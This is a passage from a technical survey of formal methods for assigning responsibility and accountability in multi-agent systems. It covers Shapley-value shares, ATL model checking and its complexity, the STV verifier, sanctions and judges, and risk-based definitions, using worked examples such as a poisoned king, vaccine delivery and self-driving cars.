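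They illustrate this with two cars that approach a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If the first car had braked, it would have failed to stop with probability 0.2, and the second with probability 0.6. The score of the first car alone is 0.6, the chance of a crash if only the second car brakes. The score of the second car alone is 0.2. Both together score 1, and the empty group scores 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, the chance of a crash if both brake. The shares are

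- first car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64
- second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The first car has the larger share because its braking would have been more likely to work. The shares total 0.88 because they exclude the 0.12 chance of a crash that no choice of strategies could have removed. If both cars brake and crash anyway, both shares are 0. In the king's case, which involves no chance, the method gives the same shares as the causal column of the table.

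Mu and Najib recognise that such shares do not generally add up for "A or B". "Crash or no crash" is certain to happen, so nobody is responsible for it, although a driver may be responsible for the crash. They claim that the shares do add up if the two outcomes cannot occur together and the agents can avoid both. The lone guard example disproves this. Suppose that any attack by the raider hits whichever target the guard leaves unprotected. The guard protects the king, and the raider robs the treasury. The guard and the raider each have a share of 1/2 for the robbery and 0 for the murder, which did not happen. But the raider's share for "murder or robbery" is 1 rather than 1/2, because the guard could not have protected both targets.

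## Automatic checking and use in machine accountability

### Responsibility as a formula

A person can work through the king's seven states by hand, but a larger system needs a program. Yazdanpanah and colleagues therefore translate their definition into ATLir, a version of alternating-time temporal logic, which is a language for stating what groups can bring about. The i stands for imperfect information and the r for strategies without memory. A model checker is a program that determines whether a formula is true in a given state of a game structure.

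The translation needs only one kind of formula:

⟨⟨G⟩⟩ □ ¬φ

Here φ describes the bad outcome, for example "the king is dead", and ¬φ is its negation. The box □ means "now and at every later point", and ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ means that group G has a uniform strategy that ensures the condition written after it, whatever the other agents do. The whole formula is true in a state if G can ensure that the outcome never happens from that state onward.

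For a history h that ends in state q, group G is responsible for φ if

1. φ is true in q, and
2. h contains a state q′ in which ⟨⟨G⟩⟩ □ ¬φ is true, while the same formula is false there for every smaller group inside G.

In q4, for instance, the formula is true for West-South and false for West alone, South alone and the empty group, so West-South is responsible.

### How hard the check is

By Theorem 5.1, checking responsibility is Δ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning that it belongs to a class of problems called Δ₂ᴾ and is at least as hard as any other problem in that class. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a program can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, though finding one may take far longer. Δ₂ᴾ contains the problems that a program can solve in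 polynomial time if it can also use an NP solver that returns each answer in a single step.

Yazdanpanah and colleagues show that the problem belongs to the class by counting calls to a model checker for ATLir, whose task is known to be in Δ₂ᴾ. One call checks that φ is true in q. Then, for each of the k earlier states in the history, one call tests the group G, and |G| more calls test the groups left when each member is removed in turn. The total is 1 + k(1 + |G|) calls, or seven for West-South in the king's case.

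The check can skip groups with two or more members removed. A strategy that works for a small group works whatever everyone else does, so it still works if others join and act as they please. If any smaller group could have prevented the outcome, some group with only one member removed could have too. For a group of 20, this reduces the number of tests at each state from over a million to 21.

The printed proof tests the reduced groups in q instead of q′, which looks like a slip. The outcome has already happened in q, so no group can prevent it there, and the minimality test would exclude nobody.

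The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as any in Δ₂ᴾ. In 2006, Jamroga and Jürgen Dix had shown how to turn any instance of a known Δ₂ᴾ-complete problem into a game structure and a formula Φ that is true in the structure's first state exactly when the answer to the instance is yes. Yazdanpanah and colleagues put a new state in front of this structure and add a new agent, who can either loop in the new state forever or enter the old structure. If the agent enters, it is responsible exactly when Φ is true on entry, because looping would have prevented Φ. A program that could settle every question of responsibility could therefore also solve the Δ₂ᴾ-complete problem.

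The only difficult part of this construction is checking whether the "bad outcome" has happened, because Φ is a complicated statement about what groups can bring about, with similar statements nested inside it. The outcomes in the paper's examples are plain propositions such as "the king is dead", which a program can look up in the state.

The test is easier, though still difficult, for plain propositions. *Strategic (Timed) Computation Tree Logic* (2023) gives an NP procedure for a formula with no nested strategic statements. The procedure guesses a strategy, deletes every transition that the strategy rules out, and checks what remains. The responsibility test combines several such checks, none of which depends on the result of another. A program can therefore send them all to the NP solver at once, which places the test in Θ₂ᴾ, a class that most complexity theorists believe is smaller than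 Δ₂ᴾ.

The test remains NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, because agents must act the same way in states they cannot tell apart. Satisfiability, the standard hard problem in NP, asks whether some choice of true or false for each variable meets every condition on a list, such as "x is true or y is false". In a game version, an opponent picks a condition and the agent picks a variable to meet it. The agent must then give that variable's value without seeing which condition was picked. A uniform strategy without memory gives each variable the same value every time, so the agent has a sure way to win exactly when all the conditions can be met together. Suppose we add an opening move in which the agent can also lose immediately, and it does. Deciding whether the agent is responsible for losing then requires solving the satisfiability problem.

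If agents could see everything, a model checker could work backwards from the bad states and mark each state from which the group cannot avoid them. This takes polynomial time, but *Pretty Good Strategies and Where to Find Them* (2023) notes that such methods do not carry over directly to imperfect information. An action that works in one state may fail in another that looks the same to the agent.

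### The polynomial-time alternative

Baier and colleagues prove that a program can check all their notions of responsibility in polynomial time, and they list this as an advantage over the 2019 paper. To test whether a group had a known strategy, they treat its members as one player and everyone else as its opponent. They add an opening move in which the opponent picks one of the states the group could not tell apart. If the group can be certain of winning this game, it had a known strategy. Algorithms for two-player games can determine this in polynomial time.

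The two results measure complexity against different inputs. Baier and colleagues' program takes the full game tree as input, in which every possible course of play appears separately, whereas a concurrent epistemic game structure can reuse its states. A system with a few states and one yes-or-no choice per round has a tree with over a million end points after 20 rounds. An algorithm that is polynomial in the size of the tree can therefore be exponential in the size of the structure. In Baier and colleagues' games, the outcome is also just a label on each end point, so the nested formulas that make the problem in Theorem 5.1 hard cannot occur.

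They also assume perfect recall. In the satisfiability game, a player with perfect recall would remember the condition, so the player could call the same variable true for one condition and false for another and always win. The game would then no longer encode a hard problem. But memory can make checking harder. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) lists ATL with imperfect information and perfect recall as undecidable, which means that no program can answer every question correctly. That result applies to structures whose runs never end. Baier and colleagues avoid the problem by using finite trees and letting the members of a group pool what they know.

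Dividing responsibility among individuals takes further computation, because the Shapley formula runs over all groups of agents. The leaders in the king's case form 16 groups, but 30 agents would form over a billion.

### A tool for checking strategies

Kurpiewski, Jamroga and Knapik (2019) presented STV, a model checker for strategies under imperfect information, at the conference where the responsibility paper appeared. They cite that paper, which Jamroga co-wrote, for a possible application of the tool. None of STV's five built-in scenarios, which include a voting procedure, a team of drones and the card game bridge, is about responsibility.

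STV (StraTegic Verifier) has two ways to avoid trying every strategy when checking whether a group can succeed. The first uses two easier checks. If a stricter condition holds, the answer is yes, and if the group would fail even with perfect information, the answer is no. Otherwise, this method gives no answer. The second searches through strategies and discards a partial strategy when another one leaves the opponents fewer possibilities.

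In the second-smallest bridge scenario, this search was several hundred thousand times as fast as MCMAS, an established model checker. MCMAS timed out in all the larger scenarios, and STV's search ran out of memory in the two largest. In a game where teams of workers attack castles, STV's search solved six of seven settings. Kurpiewski and colleagues concluded that no existing tool could handle "even toy examples in a satisfactory way".

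Unlike the 2019 definition, STV requires a known strategy, so it would not count South as able to save the king alone in the variant where only South's antidote is in the wine.

Two later versions of STV address the size of the models. The version in *STV+AGR* (2022) checks a system piece by piece, using assumptions about how the other pieces behave. The version in *STV+Reductions* (2023) shrinks the model before checking it and lets users load their own models from a text file, which they would need to do for a responsibility case. The 2023 paper still calls the problem "notoriously hard". *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) still lists STV among the effective tools for logics of this family, along with MCMAS and the newer VITAMIN.

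### Judges and sanctions

Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest that courts could use responsibility values to divide a penalty. The law sets a sanction for an outcome, the test identifies who is responsible, and the responsibility values determine how much each of them pays. If the fine for the king's death were 12 gold coins, South would pay 6 and the others 2 each.

This is more complicated if the court fines only one responsible group. West and South have shares of 1/6 and 1/2, which add up to 2/3. The court could collect 8 coins from them and forgo the rest, or scale up their shares so that West pays 3 and South pays 9. The proposal has no rule for choosing between these options. A more basic problem is that South would owe just as much if the poison had killed the king and South had done nothing.

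The test also assumes an omniscient judge. For future work, Yazdanpanah and colleagues propose making the judge an agent in the model who cannot tell some histories apart. A cautious judge would hold a group responsible only if it is responsible in every history the judge considers possible. A credulous judge would do so if the group is responsible in at least one of them. They suggest caution for a judge looking for a killer and credulity for a physician looking for the virus that caused a death, since treating one virus too many does less harm than blaming one person too many.

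Suppose the chamberlain knows that the king died after drinking, but not what was in the wine before West and South acted. The history could have passed through any of the four wine states. If a group needs to be minimal at only one state, a cautious chamberlain finds the same four groups responsible as before, because they qualify in every case. A credulous chamberlain also finds South alone and West alone responsible.

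If a group has to be minimal across the whole history, the cautious chamberlain cannot name any responsible group, despite knowing that there is one in every possible history. South qualifies alone unless both poison pills were in the wine, in which case only the original four groups qualify. None of those four qualifies if the wine contained only East's pill. The ambiguity in the minimality condition therefore matters more for an ignorant judge than for an omniscient one.

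### Accountability for tasks

Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues (2021), in *Applying Strategic Reasoning for Accountability Ascription in Multiagent Teams*, define accountability as responsibility for failing to deliver a task that a team was given and was able to fulfil. This adds the element of duty that the 2019 definition lacks. A team is weakly accountable for a task at state q if

1. the task is unfulfilled in q,
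2. the team was expected to have fulfilled it by then, and
3. at some point on the history, when the team already had the task, it had a strategy to fulfil it by q.

A weakly accountable team is accountable without qualification if no smaller team within it is weakly accountable. A smaller team can be weakly accountable only if it was also given the task, so a team can be accountable even if some of its members were not needed.

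Their example is a project to deliver and inject six units of vaccine. Agents a1, a2 and a3 can deliver five, three and two units. a1 and a3 receive the delivery task at the start, and two other agents receive the injection task once the vaccine arrives. If it never arrives, a1 and a3 are accountable for the missing delivery. Nobody is accountable for the missing injections, because the system never reaches the state in which that task would be assigned. If all six agents had received the whole project at the start, they would be weakly accountable for both failures.

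Checking accountability takes polynomial time because the 2021 paper returns to perfect information. For each team with the task, the algorithm goes back through the history and uses a model checker to test whether the team could have fulfilled the task. As printed, it goes back to the first state, including states before the team received the task. It could therefore hold a team accountable for an opportunity that had passed by the time the team received the task, which the definition does not allow. Checking only the states from the allocation onward would fix this.

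The paper also gives a faster way to compute individual shares. If k teams are accountable, each team gets 1/k of the total, which its members split equally. Suppose the delivery task went to a1 and a2, with a1 and a3 as a backup. Each pair gets 1/2, so a1 gets 1/4 from each pair, or 1/2 in total, and a2 and a3 get 1/4 each.

These are Shapley values, but of a different game from the 2019 paper's, because a group's score rises with each accountable team it contains. The 2019 rule would give a1 a share of 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each. In the king's case, the 2021 rule would reduce South's share from 1/2 to 3/8 and raise each other leader's share from 1/6 to 5/24.

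Yazdanpanah, Stein and colleagues suggest using their method after an imperfect-information test like the one from 2019. The method runs in time proportional to the length of the list of teams, which is short if only a few teams were given the task. Without that restriction, the list can be long. For example, if any six of eleven voters could have blocked a decision, there are 462 minimal groups.

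### Ignorance and risk

Dastani and Yazdanpanah (2022), in *Responsibility of AI Systems*, survey ways to trace a harmful outcome to the AI systems, or parts of them, that contributed to it. They distinguish event-oriented approaches, such as Chockler and Halpern's, from agent-oriented ones, which start from what groups of agents can do. They place the 2019 paper among the agent-oriented approaches and credit it with taking the agents' knowledge into account, but they think norms and preferences still need to be added. They would leave the final decision to courts, supported by automated reasoning tools.

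Dastani and Yazdanpanah apply the 2019 paper to two self-driving cars, blue and red, that approach a junction where a pedestrian, Alice, is in the way. A building hides her from blue, but red can see her and could warn blue. Both cars drive on, and one of them hits her. If red warned blue, they assign each car 1/2 of the responsibility. If red did not, they excuse blue, because blue supposedly had no strategy to avoid the harm.

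The 2019 definition does not support this excuse. Blue could have stopped, which would have kept it from hitting Alice whether or not she was there, so stopping is a uniform strategy and also a known one. If each car would have hit her even if the other had stopped, the two are responsible as a pair, with 1/2 each, whether or not red gave a warning. Blue lacked a reason to stop, but requiring a known strategy only excuses agents that don't know how to avoid a danger, not those that are unaware of it.

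Gladyshev and colleagues also require known strategies, but they focus mainly on harm that could have happened but did not. In one of their two examples, a medical adviser chooses among treatments for a patient who has a 60% chance of dying untreated. The chance falls to 55% with treatment A, 30% with B and 10% with C. No treatment is certain to save the patient, so under a test that requires certain prevention the adviser is never responsible, even after choosing A. In the other example, a self-driving car has a 0.001% risk of an accident. It can keep its speed, speed up and raise the risk to 0.005%, or stop at a parking lot and remove the risk. Under the usual test, a car that speeds up is responsible only if it crashes.

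Gladyshev and colleagues therefore define responsibility by the level of risk, whether or not the harm occurs. Under one definition, a group is responsible if it knew of a joint action that would have made the risk lower than it is now. Under another, it is responsible if the risk has risen and the group knew how to keep it from rising.

| Choice | Risk before | Risk after | Responsible for not minimising risk | Responsible for increasing risk |
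|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60% | 55% | yes | no |
| Treatment B | 60% | 30% | yes | no |
| Treatment C | 60% | 10% | no | no |
| Car keeps its speed | 0.001% | 0.001% | yes | no |
| Car speeds up | 0.001% | 0.005% | yes | yes |
| Car stops | 0.001% | 0 | no | no |

Neither definition suits both cases. The one that requires the lowest risk makes any car responsible for driving at normal speed, while the other does not make an adviser responsible for picking the worst of three treatments. Gladyshev and colleagues accept that different settings need different definitions, and they regard the logic for expressing these definitions as their main contribution.

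Model checking for this logic takes polynomial time, but again the input differs from that of Theorem 5.1. The models are trees, the definitions cover a fixed number of past steps, and the formulas list the possible joint actions and smaller groups one by one. The shortcut of removing one member at a time also fails, because Gladyshev and colleagues require every member of the group to know that the strategy works, so a group can lose its ability when someone less informed joins. A group of three may then contain one agent who could have prevented the harm alone, even though no pair in the group meets this requirement.

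### From worked examples to running systems

The poisoned wine, the vaccines, the junction and the treatments are all hypothetical examples. Galimullin and colleagues mention that researchers have used logics of the same family to verify real systems, including e-voting protocols, autonomous submarines and smart contracts. They do not present any of these as a case of assigning responsibility.

Their own work is closer to how a designer would use the 2019 paper, to check in advance whether agents have the abilities they need. They extend the logic with operations that give an agent an action or take one away. In their example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a patient and can move it only by going in the same direction. One robot cannot turn right, so they have to take the tank across a warm balcony, where it should not go. If the designer gives that robot the missing action and stops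 the other from going left until they reach the patient, the tank cannot end up on the balcony before then. With perfect information, checking whether a given change works takes polynomial time, while deciding whether a suitable change of limited size exists is NP-complete.

All these methods start from a finished model of the system. For a team of language-model agents, an investigator would first have to decide what counts as a state, which actions each agent had in each state, and which states each agent could not tell apart. The last decision would be especially hard, because two situations can differ by a sentence that was in an agent's input but that the agent did not take into account.
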